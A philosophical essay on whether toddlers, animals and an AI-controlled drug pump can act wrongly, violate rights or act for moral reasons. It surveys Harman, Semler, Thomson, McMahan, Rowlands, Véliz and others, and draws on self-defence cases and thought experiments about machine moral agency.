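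### Gilbert Harman's invaders

Gilbert Harman ties wrongness to the agent's reasons. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he discusses what he calls inner judgements, such as "she ought not to have done that" and "it was wrong of her to do it". These imply that the agent had reasons not to do it, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. On his view, people have such moral reasons because they have agreed with others on how to behave, usually without saying so.

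Harman asks us to imagine intelligent beings from outer space who don't care at all about human life. The fact that an attack would injure us gives them no reason to hold back. He thinks it would be odd to say that it was wrong of them to attack. We would fight them and think of them as dreadful enemies, but that is a different kind of judgement. He says much the same about a contented professional killer who grew up among criminals and feels only contempt for everyone else.

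Unlike toddlers, the invaders could presumably master our rules, but they fall outside inner judgements because they don't share our reasons. The toddler and the controller also fall outside, since neither has agreed to anything. What they do can still have a bad outcome, just as the invasion would be a disaster by our standards. Harman's view therefore fits well with the claim that a source without values can produce a morally relevant outcome, but it denies that such a source can do wrong.

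But Harman's view may also let off the murderous nurse. Suppose she cares nothing for her patients and has never accepted that she shouldn't kill them. By his standard, it would then be odd to say that it was wrong of her to give the overdose. Harman could reply that most murderers do accept a rule against murder, at least when someone is trying to murder them, and that we can still call the others evil. Even so, caring less about other people shouldn't keep someone from having done wrong.

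Harman notices that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. That may only be because it is an understatement, like "Everest is quite tall", which also sounds too weak but is true. Understatement doesn't explain the toddler case, because "it was wrong of the toddler to kill that man" sounds too strong. Harman's conclusion is therefore more convincing about agents who can't share our reasons than about those who merely don't.

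### Objective wrongness

Anyone who claims that the toddler did wrong will probably want an account of wrongness that ignores what he believed. Spelman notes that consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics have all traditionally taken an objectivist form. Classic consequentialism requires agents to do what produces the most value, not what they think will, so by that standard the toddler did wrong whatever he understood.

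However, objectivism is only a claim about what obligations don't depend on, so it leaves open who has them. Kantians have traditionally been objectivists, yet they usually think that only rational beings have duties. For the standard to cover the toddler, the consequentialist needs to add that it applies to every agent with more than one option. It then also applies to the lion and, if the controller acts, to the controller. On this view, a lion did wrong by hunting if it could have lived on carrion and this would have caused less suffering overall.

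Semler replies that no one expects a lion to comply with a rule against killing, because wrongness means nothing to a lion. A consequentialist can answer that calling the hunt wrong means only that the lion had a better option, not that anyone expects it to follow a rule. This answer is consistent, but it makes the disagreement much less interesting. Two people who argue over whether the toddler did wrong may agree that the death was bad, that he had a better option and that nobody should blame him. They then disagree only about whether "wrong" should mean more than "worse than something else the agent could have done".

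Semler thinks we should distinguish how good an outcome is from whether an act is wrong. A world of a million happy people is better than a world of a million unhappy people, however either came about, but only an agent can act wrongly by choosing to create the unhappy world.

### Semler's two kinds of moral agent

Semler's view falls between the view that only responsible agents can act wrongly and the view that any agent can. She distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose acts can be right or wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, who can also be to blame for what they do. Every responsible moral agent is a deontic one, but a deontic moral agent need not be responsible.

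A deontic moral agent needs moral concepts and the mental states that let it act intentionally. To be responsible, it must also be able to respond to moral reasons, which means seeing certain facts as reasons for or against doing something and changing its behaviour accordingly. It also needs moral understanding, which is some grasp of why an act matters morally and how different moral reasons fit together. A responsible agent has these capacities but can fail to use them.

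She tests the distinction on some difficult cases.

| Case | Acts on purpose | Has moral concepts | Responsible | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lion | Yes | No | No | Any sense of morality |
| A toddler | Yes | No | No | Any grasp of moral words |
| Lennie, in *Of Mice and Men* | Yes | To some extent | No | Enough moral understanding |
| A psychopath, on one common account | Yes | Yes | No | Responsiveness to moral reasons |
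| Huckleberry Finn | Yes | Yes | No | Enough moral understanding |
| An ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Lennie, who has a serious cognitive impairment, kills animals and eventually a woman without meaning to, but he knows to some degree that he has done something wrong. He seems to have acted wrongly without being fully to blame. The psychopath's case is less clear. Semler describes someone who knows which acts are wrong but doesn't see their wrongness as a reason to avoid them, though she admits that the evidence about how real psychopaths reason is thin and conflicting.

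Huck is the most debatable case. He helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck responds to what makes his act right, even though he can't say what it is. Semler agrees, but denies that Huck deserves praise, because he doesn't understand enough about morality to be responsible for what he does. This seems harsh, because Huck is a teenager, and even many adults who help fugitives couldn't explain how their reasons fit together. But her distinction between wrongness and blame doesn't depend on her view of Huck, since someone could require less understanding for responsibility and still think that Lennie does wrong without being to blame.

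One objection is that children and people like Lennie are simply responsible to a lesser degree, so there is no need for a separate category. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, and that an act may be right in some ways and wrong in others. But she thinks an agent either is or isn't the sort of thing whose acts we can judge as right or wrong. That is hard to reconcile with how children develop. A child learns what "wrong" means over months, and no parent could say exactly when biting became wrong. Semler allows for borderline cases, which helps, though it might be simpler to say that this kind of agency also comes in degrees.

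Another objection is that we tell children they have done wrong only to teach them. Semler replies that when we discuss Suzie, a child who punches a classmate, among ourselves, we still say that the punch was wrong, though there is nobody to teach. We also say that what psychopaths do is wrong, though we may think they will never learn. This is a good reply for children of Suzie's age. But Semler seems to need the explanation she rejects for toddlers, because parents tell them that biting is wrong, and on her view a toddler's biting isn't wrong.

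There is still some reason to accept her requirement of moral concepts. Lennie and Suzie can roughly apply the word "wrong" to what they did, so they could have used that verdict beforehand, even if they were too impulsive or confused to use it well. That meets the second premise of the "ought implies can" argument, which sets a lower standard than being open to blame. The argument therefore rules out wrongdoing by the toddler without ruling it out for everyone who is blameless by nature.

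The controller is unlikely to meet this standard. Semler argues that the AI systems of early 2025 had no mental states and so didn't act, let alone act wrongly. Even if the controller's stored numbers count as beliefs, those beliefs are about pain and doses rather than right and wrong.

We may still say that the controller "did the wrong thing", but as Semler points out, we say that of any computer that malfunctions. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) discuss a similar use of "ought" from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who says that a toaster ought to toast bread. A toaster that doesn't is defective. In the same sense, a weapon ought to fire when an authorised operator tells it to, even if the target is an innocent civilian. A machine can therefore do what it ought to as a machine of its kind while the person using it commits murder.

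### From the robot's freedom to the designer's

If robots can't do wrong, it might seem to follow that we should build them to do things that would be wrong for us. Many people believe in constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways, such as killing a patient for his organs, even when doing so would have better results. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves discuss what constraints mean for machines in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection. Constraints apply to moral agents, and robots aren't moral agents, so constraints don't bind them and their behaviour can be judged only by its results.

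According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the collection in The Philosophers' Magazine, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue in their chapter that the ethics of robots should be consequentialist, but that this doesn't make it permissible for people to create such robots. People are moral agents, so constraints still apply to them.

A person can act wrongly by using a machine that has no duties of its own. Philippa Foot and Thomson both discuss a machine that can release a gas to save five dying patients, but whose fumes will travel into the next room and kill a healthy person. Francis and Karhu report that both philosophers think it would be wrong to switch the machine on. Similarly, if an engineer programs a pump to kill one patient so that his organs can save five, she can't excuse herself by saying that pumps aren't subject to moral constraints, any more than a poisoner can by saying the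 same of cyanide.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think that builders may sometimes ignore constraints because of how risk affects moral reasons. Francis and Karhu explain this with an example. Suppose it is wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches. It might still be permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches, if the reason against harming shrinks faster than the probability of harm while the reason to help shrinks only in proportion to the probability of helping. It might then be permissible to program a machine to kill in a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

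Francis and Karhu doubt that harms and benefits differ in this way. They also point out that companies sell many cars. If each car has a 0.01% chance of ever encountering such a situation, and a company sells 100,000 cars, ten will encounter one on average. The chance that none will is roughly 0.0045%. So the company can't treat the killing as a remote possibility, even though each buyer can.

Nevertheless, they agree that we may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a person to do. They argue that programming a machine isn't the same as performing each of its acts. An engineer who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake, but the car may brake many times or never. Engineers usually have to choose the disposition before they know whom it will help or harm.

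In their main example, a medical robot looks after three unconscious patients, Ali (blood type A), Bianca (B) and Annabelle (AB). They have the same disease, which will soon develop into an A, B or AB form. Each form is equally likely, and all three patients will develop the same one. Without treatment, the patient whose blood type matches the form will survive and the other two will die. The robot can give a drug to all three or to none. If it gives the drug, the matching patient will die and the other two will recover.

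Suppose a doctor waits until she knows that the disease has taken the AB form. If she then gives the drug, she kills Annabelle, who would have lived, to save Ali and Bianca. Many people would think this wrong. Now suppose an engineer must program the robot before anyone knows which form the disease will take. Giving the drug lowers each patient's chance of dying from two in three to one in three. The engineer can justify the program to all three patients, so Francis and Karhu think she is permitted to have the robot give the drug.

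This verdict is plausible, but it does not depend on the robot's freedom from duties. Francis and Karhu also consider a person who has to give the order after the disease has developed but before anyone knows which form it has taken. They think this person may order the drug too, although she is under the same constraints as anyone else. Suppose instead that the engineer learns in advance that the disease will take the AB form. If she programs the robot to give the drug, she knowingly arranges for Annabelle to die, which seems no better than giving it to her by hand. The robot is as free of duties as before, so the verdict changed because of what the engineer knew.

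The robot's freedom matters more in another of their examples. A police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots and announces that the robots will respond to any kidnapping by killing both the kidnappers and the hostages. If would-be kidnappers believe this, there will probably be no kidnappings. Francis and Karhu think it may well be permissible to program the robots this way, but that it would be wrong for a human operator to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping.

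If the department had given the same standing order to human officers and a kidnapping took place, each officer would have to disobey or do wrong. A kidnapper might well bet that they would disobey. A robot will carry out the order without doing wrong, so the policy can work without the department asking anyone to become a murderer, which removes one objection to it. But if a kidnapper hasn't heard the announcement, the hostages will die because the department programmed the robots to kill them.

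## Whether a blameless threat violates its victim's rights

The murderous nurse did something wrong, and she also wronged the man on the pump. His family may suffer more than he did, but he had the right that she not kill him. It is less clear that he had such a right against a toddler or a machine. The answer affects what other people may do to stop the toddler or the machine, and perhaps what his family can ask for afterwards.

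### Rights and duties between two parties

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in the 1910s that people use "a right" for several different things. In the strictest sense, which he called a claim, one party's right matches another party's duty. If Ben borrows £20 from Ann and promises to return it by Friday, Ann's claim to the money and Ben's duty to pay are the same relation, described from each side. If he doesn't pay, he wrongs Ann but not her sister, even if the sister was hoping to borrow the money next. Hohfeld also described privileges. A person has a privilege to do something when they have no duty to anyone not to do it.

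Some rights exist only because of local rules. Thomson (1990) says her town's rules give her a right that her neighbours not leave rubbish outside her house except on Wednesdays. The right not to be killed is more general, since each person seems to hold it against everyone else. It is unclear whether anyone can hold it against something that has no control over what it does.

### The falling man

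You are lying on your deck below a cliff when a gust of wind blows a heavy man off the top. If he lands on you, you will die and he will survive, because you will break his fall. You have just enough time to shift your awning, which will deflect him onto the road and kill him.

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) thinks you may shift your awning to deflect the falling man, even though this will kill him. In her main version a villain pushes him, but she says it would make no difference if the wind had blown him off. She compares him with two truck drivers who are trying to run you down, one because he hates you and the other because somebody has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. She thinks you may use an anti-tank gun on either driver. The falling man will kill you without attacking you, as a falling piano could.

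The fact that someone will otherwise kill you can't be enough to justify killing him. If it were, the driver who hates you could shoot you as you raised your gun and plead self-defence. Thomson calls that plea a bad joke, and she explains what is wrong with it in terms of rights. Applied to the falling man, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he lands on you and kills you, he will violate that right.
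3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. Someone who will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him has no right that you not kill him.
5. So you may shift the awning.

The argument doesn't justify killing bystanders. Suppose you are running from a gunman, and your only escape is across a narrow bridge with a man already on it. The man on the bridge isn't about to violate any of your rights, so he keeps his own, and you may not knock him off the bridge to get across.

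The second step is the controversial one. Thomson defends it first for the drugged driver. He has a complete excuse, but an excuse isn't a permission, and he has no privilege of killing you. He therefore has a duty not to kill you, and you have a matching claim against him. She thinks the same is true of the falling man, although he isn't doing anything.

She supports this with an observation from Frances Kamm. If the falling man could steer, he would have to steer away from you, even if that meant a greater sacrifice than a passer-by would have to make to save you. Your having a right against him would explain why. But this is better evidence about a man who can steer than about one who can't, because we would expect someone who can choose where his body lands to have a duty to choose carefully.

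### The falling stone

Suppose the wind blows a stone of the same weight off the cliff instead. The stone has no privilege of killing you either, so by the same reasoning it has a duty not to land on you and will violate your right if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) lists several philosophers who think this implication discredits Thomson's view, including Otsuka in *Killing the innocent in self-defense* (1994). If stones can't violate rights, then a man doesn't violate one merely by falling on someone.

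The mistake seems to be inferring "has a duty" from "has no privilege". That inference works for anyone who is choosing what to do, but a stone has neither privileges nor duties. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, makes a similar point using Thomson's own account of rights. Thomson holds that a person's having a right consists in others being under certain moral constraints. McMahan replies that constraints can apply only to what responsible agents do, so neither a boulder nor a charging tiger can violate a right. The man has no more control over his fall than the boulder does.

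Thomson could limit her view to moral agents, as Kamm suggests. It would then apply to the falling man, who is still a moral agent as he falls, but not to the stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can fail in a duty without exercising their agency, as when someone promises to meet a friend for lunch and forgets. But the person who forgot made the promise and could have written it down, while the falling man made no promise and can do nothing about his fall.

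The limit also has an odd result. Suppose the wind blows a mother and her toddler off the cliff, and each is heavy enough to kill someone below. The mother is a moral agent, so she would violate the right of the person she landed on, and that person would be permitted to deflect her. The toddler isn't a moral agent, so the argument would give no permission to deflect him, even though his mother has no more control over where she lands than he does.

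McMahan also objects using the case of an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless somebody leaves. Each passenger's weight threatens all the others. If people can violate rights without doing anything, everyone aboard seems about to violate everyone else's right and so to have lost their own. Any passenger could then permissibly throw any other overboard. Thomson might reply that nobody has a right not to be endangered in this way. McMahan answers that a passenger with a life jacket who climbed in hoping to sink the boat would clearly threaten the others' rights, and that on Thomson's view his malice can't explain the difference.

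### Whether you may still defend yourself

Otsuka and McMahan think the falling man will not violate your right. If they are correct, Thomson's argument gives no reason to think he has lost his own right, and they conclude that you may not kill him. Thomson expected people who disagreed with her about rights to disagree about the awning case too, and she counted this as support for her explanation of self-defence.

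Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, also argues from a trolley case. A runaway trolley is about to hit you, and you can destroy it with a grenade. He thinks you may not throw the grenade if it will also kill an innocent person beside the track, and that it shouldn't matter if that person is trapped inside the trolley instead. If you may not kill someone trapped inside the thing that threatens you, he doesn't see how it could be permissible to kill someone whose own falling body threatens you.

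Some people will say you may throw the grenade in the first case because the death is only a side effect. Otsuka therefore prefers one of Thomson's examples, in which a subway train is coming and the only refuge is a small alcove with a man in it. Thomson agrees that you may not force your way in and crush him. Otsuka sees no relevant difference between crushing this man and killing the falling man, since in each case an innocent person's body is in the way of your survival.

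Helen Frowe replies that killing bystanders is worse because it exploits them, whereas killing a threat only removes it. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, answers that you wouldn't be exploiting the man on the bridge either, since you would be better off if he weren't there. Frowe agrees that you may not kill him. To defend moving the awning, she therefore needs some other difference between a person who blocks your escape and one who will land on you. The two clearly differ in their causal roles, but it is hard to see why that should make it permissible to kill the falling man, who has no more control over what happens than the man on the bridge.

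Still, McMahan admits that most people think you may kill the falling man. Some philosophers try to accommodate this by saying that you may give your own life extra weight, even though he keeps his right not to be killed. On this view, the falling man may do the same and fight back. But these philosophers must then explain why this permission doesn't also let you crush the man in the alcove. Thomson also objects that if you may do something to save your own life, you may surely do it to save someone you love.

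### Responsible without being to blame

Otsuka and McMahan don't require that a threat be blameworthy. In Otsuka's example, you reach out to shake a foreign dignitary's hand, and someone projects a realistic image of a pistol onto yours. The dignitary reasonably believes you are an assassin and draws her own gun. She isn't to blame, but she is sane, nobody is coercing her, and she knows the shot will probably kill you. Otsuka thinks this makes her responsible enough that you may kill her in self-defence.

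McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls someone liable to be killed if killing them would not wrong them. He thinks people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through action that lacks an objective justification. For example, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk to others, so McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill him if there is no other way to survive. But if a villain has wired someone's phone to a bomb and the owner is about to make a call, the owner couldn't have foreseen the danger, so on this account he is no more liable than the falling man.

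The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rests a lot on a small difference in foreseeability. Someone could draw the line elsewhere and still agree that a threat with no responsibility at all isn't liable.

### A dog, a toddler and a pump

The table applies both views to several things that might kill you. It assumes that the controller isn't a responsible agent.

| What is about to kill you | Violates your right, on Thomson's view | Violates your right, on McMahan's view | Wronged if you destroy or kill it, on McMahan's view |
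|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Yes, unless only moral agents can | No | No |
| Pump controller | Yes, unless only moral agents can | No | Not if it isn't a moral patient |
| Charging dog | Yes, unless only moral agents can | No | Yes, if dogs have a right not to be killed |
| Toddler | Yes, unless only moral agents can | No | Yes |
| Falling man | Yes | No | Yes |
| Careful driver | Yes | Yes | No |

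McMahan has a further reason to deny that animals violate rights. If they could, and if their prey had rights too, people would always be permitted to stop lions from killing gazelles, and might even have a duty to. But nearly everyone thinks you may shoot a dog that is about to kill you. If the dog has a right not to be killed and hasn't lost it, the best justification for shooting it is probably that your death would be much worse than the dog's. Someone who thinks a dog's life matters as much as a person's can't use this justification, and on McMahan's view would have to treat the dog like the falling man.

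Stopping the toddler is usually easy to justify. A nurse may grab his hand, and even sprain his wrist if she has to, because a sprain is much less bad than a death. But the man on the pump might have no way to stop the toddler except to kill him by tipping a heavy oxygen cylinder onto him. Without the limit to moral agents, Thomson's argument permits this, and it would permit a nurse to do it for the man. Otsuka and McMahan would forbid it, because the toddler can't be responsible for the threat he poses. McMahan says the same of a 12-year-old whom an army has abducted, lied to and drugged, and who is about to kill a soldier on the just side.

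Many people will find this too much to ask of the soldier, but will hesitate to say that the patient may tip the cylinder. If McMahan is correct, the toddler can't violate anyone's rights, but he can still have rights of his own. Otsuka remarks that crushing a two-year-old in the alcove is at least as clearly wrong as crushing an adult.

The defender may also have to accept some harm. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that someone threatened by a person who isn't culpable must share the harm or risk equally with that person if doing so lets both survive. If the man could cover the button with his hand and suffer only a broken finger, he should do that before seriously injuring the toddler. On Ford's account, he would owe the murderous nurse less consideration.

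The controller is a much easier case. Suppose it has chosen 100 mg and a nurse can stop it only by smashing the pump. She doesn't need to know whether it is about to violate the patient's right. Killing the falling man is hard to justify because he has a claim not to be killed, and anyone who defends killing him has to show that he has lost that claim or that something outweighs it. If the controller isn't a moral patient, it has no such claim, and destroying it doesn't wrong it.

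Other people may still have a complaint if the nurse smashes the pump. The hospital owns it, so she shouldn't destroy a £5,000 machine to save a £5 hat, though she may do so to save a life. If the pump's controller also runs the ventilator at the next bed, smashing it might kill the patient there, who is as innocent as the person trapped in Otsuka's trolley.

Defence against the controller is easy to justify because the controller isn't a moral patient, not because it isn't a moral agent. If patienthood requires consciousness, destroying a machine without consciousness wouldn't wrong it, even if the machine could be responsible for what it did and so might violate the man's right. If the controller had a welfare and a right not to be destroyed, its lack of responsibility would count in its favour. On McMahan's view, it would keep that right, as the toddler does.

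### What the victim can still claim

Even if the controller can't violate the man's right, he has claims against the people around him. A nurse who sees the dose and can unplug the pump owes it to him to do so. If she does nothing, she wrongs him, just as she would if a tremor had moved the dial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who refuses to rescue a drowning man because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Some philosophers think her refusal makes her liable to lose a finger if that is what it takes to save him, although she didn't push him in and had no duty to give up a finger for him before she refused.

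If the man dies, his family will want an explanation. The controller's records may show how it arrived at 100 mg, but not why the hospital let it control the dose or failed to set an upper limit. For that, the family has to ask the people who made those decisions.

It is harder to argue that the victim is owed compensation. McMahan says that if the falling man only breaks your leg, no existing idea of strict liability is strict enough to make him pay damages. Being blameless is not always enough to avoid owing compensation. McMahan discusses Jules Coleman's example of a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own and, to avoid a coma, takes some of another person's without asking, leaving her enough for her own needs. She would be wrong to stop him, but he still owes her for what he took because, unlike the falling man, he chose to act.

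The controller has no money, and it would make little sense to say that it owes the family anything. The hospital is a better candidate because it chose to use a machine that carried some risk to patients, which is much the same reason McMahan gives in the case of the careful driver. The comparison isn't exact, because the pump was relieving the man's pain, while the pedestrian got nothing from the car. But if a tremor caused the overdose, the hospital had secured the pump properly, and nobody could have stopped the overdose in time, his family may have no claim to repair against anyone.

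## What moral reasons, understanding and consciousness add to an action

A hospital might put an upper limit on its pumps because it wants to keep patients alive, or because its insurer offers a discount. The patients are equally safe either way, but most people would think better of a hospital that did it for the patients' sake. Whether a pump controller can deserve such credit, or the corresponding blame, depends on what acting for a moral reason requires.

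### Doing right for the right reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges, so that even a child pays the same price as everyone else. But the shopkeeper is honest only because it is good for business. Although the child gets a fair price, Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth, meaning that it earns him no moral credit.

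The shopkeeper does the right thing partly by luck, since he would presumably cheat if cheating paid. Kant had a similar complaint about people who help others because they enjoy it. He thought they deserve encouragement, but that their help has moral worth only if they give it from duty. Many readers find this too severe. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a friend who visits a patient in hospital only because he thinks he ought to. Most patients would prefer a friend who came because he liked them.

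Nomy Arpaly, whose account of praise Véliz (2021) quotes in *Moral zombies*, keeps Kant's worry about luck but doesn't require people to think about duty to deserve praise. They only need to act for the reason that makes the act right. If a freezing stranger's need for a coat makes it right to give him one, then anyone who gives him a coat because he needs it deserves praise.

Arpaly's best-known test case is Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck paddles away from the raft intending to report Jim. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up, so he says white. He isn't acting from duty, and afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

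In 1974, Jonathan Bennett saw this as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and his bad morality. Arpaly thinks that Huck has also come to see Jim as a person after their time on the river, and that this is why he can't hand him over.

Whether she is right depends on what Huck would have done in other circumstances. A soldier who lets a prisoner escape because the sight of blood makes him ill deserves no credit, since he would have let a murderer escape too. If Huck would have handed Jim over had Jim been dull company, he was only protecting his own fun. In the novel, Jim has just called Huck the best friend he ever had, which suggests that Huck acts partly out of loyalty. Loyalty is also a moral reason, though a narrower one than Jim's right to be free.

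Suppose the controller estimates the man's pain from how often he presses a call button. If the button falls on the floor, the presses stop, the estimate drops to zero and the controller stops giving him the drug. A nurse who cared about his pain would pick the button up, whereas one who only wanted a quiet night would leave it there. The controller's behaviour is closer to the second nurse's, though it lacks her motive. It is therefore generous to say that it acts in order to relieve pain. If it has a reason for acting, that reason concerns its estimate, which usually falls when the pain does.

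### Animals that act from moral emotions

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues that some animals act for moral reasons even though they aren't responsible for what they do. He calls such an animal a moral subject, to distinguish it from both a moral agent and a moral patient. His examples include Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago. In 1996 she picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure, cradled him, and carried him to a door where staff could reach him. In a 1960s experiment, some rhesus monkeys went without food for days rather than pull a chain that delivered food but also gave another monkey an electric shock.

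A sceptic will say that the monkeys simply disliked the noise. Rowlands thinks their distress was a moral emotion if it was about the other monkey's suffering, because it would then be misguided unless that suffering was bad. A monkey can have this emotion without being able to think "suffering is bad", just as a mouse can fear danger without having a theory of it.

The traditional objection is that a motive is a moral reason only if the agent can step back and ask whether to act on it. The monkey can't do that. Its compassion just pushes it to act, as hunger does, so it makes no sense to say that the monkey *ought* to act on its compassion.

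Rowlands replies by asking how stepping back would help. If a desire can control an agent, so can a judgement about that desire, and so can a further judgement about that judgement. He calls it a "miracle of the meta" to suppose that an agent gains control as soon as it thinks about its own motives. He thinks it is enough that the animal's emotion responds reliably, and not by luck, to the features of a situation that make it good or bad.

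Rowlands is right that reflection can't create control from nothing, but it does let people correct themselves. A nurse who feels so sorry for a groaning patient that she wants to exceed the safe dose can notice that her pity is about to do harm. A gorilla presumably can't notice this about its own pity. That is a good reason to hold the nurse responsible and not the gorilla, as Rowlands accepts, but it isn't much of a reason to deny that the gorilla was being kind.

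Nailer draws a similar distinction, between basic and flexible moral agency. Basic moral agency, which he finds in toddlers, requires only desires about other people's welfare, their autonomy, or fairness towards them. A few animal species may have such desires too. Flexible moral agency requires beliefs about which actions are desirable, so that an agent can justify what it does and try to improve. He thinks this appears only in humans, and no earlier than about age three and a half. Unlike Rowlands, he thinks basic agents can deserve praise and blame, but by "blame" he means a negative attitude rather than punishment. If blaming a gorilla just means thinking it unkind, he and Rowlands disagree less than they seem to.

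The controller is a poor candidate for a moral subject because it has no compassion. It responds fairly reliably to something bad, but so does a smoke alarm. Rowlands requires the emotion as well as the reliability, which raises the question of whether the emotion has to be *felt*.

### Whether deliberation has to be conscious

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma says he thinks a moral agent has to be conscious. He says most people accept that a moral agent must also be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, it has to understand moral concepts, grasp basic principles such as not harming innocent people, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle to clear cases. Someone who could recite the rule against murder but couldn't see that it forbade setting fire to a person would not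 meet this requirement.

Dogs can act, according to Himma, but only people can deliberate on reasons. His argument from deliberation runs roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose what to do by deliberating on reasons.
2. Only a conscious being can deliberate.
3. So a moral agent must be conscious.

The second premise is the doubtful one. When a nurse decides between two doses, weighing them usually feels like something to her. But a chess program compares millions of positions before it moves, and presumably it feels nothing. Himma could deny that comparing positions is deliberating, but he would then have to say what deliberation includes besides the comparing and the feeling. Otherwise the premise would be true only because he defines deliberation as conscious.

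He also argues that it is irrational to praise or censure anything that can't feel pride or shame. This is plausible if the point of praise is to make someone feel good. But people praise the dead, who feel nothing, because of what they did. Semler similarly says that some ways of praising a nonconscious agent would be out of place, but that the agent could still be praiseworthy.

Other philosophers reject any requirement of consciousness because nobody can check whether it is met. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, finds this argument in Floridi and Sanders and in Coeckelbergh, and defends a version of it. These philosophers argue that people identify moral agents well without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. Himma replies that this confuses what makes something a moral agent with how we find out. If moral agency requires consciousness,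 we aren't justified in calling something a moral agent until we are justified in thinking it conscious.

Gudmunsen accepts that we have good evidence that other people are conscious, and limits his argument to non-humans. To answer the rest of the objection, he imagines a planet where half of the watery stuff is H2O and half is a different compound, and nobody can ever tell them apart. There, "water" would surely refer to both. He thinks "moral agent" likewise can't refer to something hidden.

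But the example seems to work because the people there have always used the word for a mixture. If all their water had been H2O, and the other compound existed only in a distant galaxy, "water" would plausibly refer to H2O even if nobody knew it. Hilary Putnam, who devised the original thought experiment, held that people meant H2O by "water" long before chemistry could identify it. Our uncontroversial examples of moral agents are human adults, who all seem to be conscious. So the comparison with water, if anything, supports Himma's view.

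Every known moral agent is conscious, but every one also has a liver, and nobody thinks a moral agent needs a liver. Anyone who thinks a moral agent needs consciousness has to explain what consciousness contributes to moral agency.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person with no inner experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise afterwards without feeling anything. Véliz accepts that it could have a moral impact on the world, since hurricanes can too, but she argues that it would not be a moral agent because it would lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

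She also considers eight senses of autonomy that Arpaly distinguishes, and concludes that only two matter for moral agency: governing oneself and responding to reasons. Being able to get by without help, for example, isn't evidence of moral agency, because a tornado can do that too. Algorithms do neither of the two things that matter, she argues, because they can't question the goals their makers gave them, and they can only be programmed, not persuaded. A program built to find customers for worthless colleges among people who have looked up payday loans will never resign and look for more ethical work.

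Some of this is out of date, because a user can now type an objection to a language model and watch it change its answer, although Véliz could say that the objection is just another input. A bigger difficulty is that none of it applies to zombies, which by definition behave exactly as people do. Some zombies would therefore resign on principle, so a program's rigidity can't show that sentience is what it lacks.

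Véliz argues separately that zombies can't act for moral reasons, because an agent that feels nothing can't value anything. In her example, a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. People can imagine the pain they might cause and flinch at the thought. An agent needn't have felt every kind of pain to act for moral reasons, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must know what pain is like.

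She adds that programs can pursue only proxies for what matters. A program that avoids making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but eventually it would meet a case they hadn't foreseen.

The controller's mistake about the fallen button fits this description. But the mistake came from a crude measure of pain, not from a lack of feeling. A better controller could detect that the button was out of reach and check the man's heart rate and expression without feeling anything. Nurses also have to judge a patient's pain from outward signs.

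Psychopaths seem to be a problem for Véliz because they can feel pain, yet many philosophers doubt that they are full moral agents. She answers that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She also suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, since the more callous ones tend to tolerate more pain.

Not everyone accepts her link between autonomy and feeling. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be individuals whose autonomy deserves respect even though they have no welfare, meaning nothing can go well or badly for them.

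### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it every sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler takes four capacities in turn, asks whether each one needs consciousness, and argues that the team could succeed, at least in principle.

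She doesn't deny that a moral agent must be aware of things in some sense. It needs what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available to its memory and reasoning. Neil Levy thinks this is the only kind of consciousness that matters for responsibility, a claim that Madva (2019) examines in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*

People can act without being conscious of it, as drivers sometimes do when they press the brake. Beliefs needn't feel like anything, and Semler thinks desires needn't either. In her example, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and wanting it needn't feel like anything.

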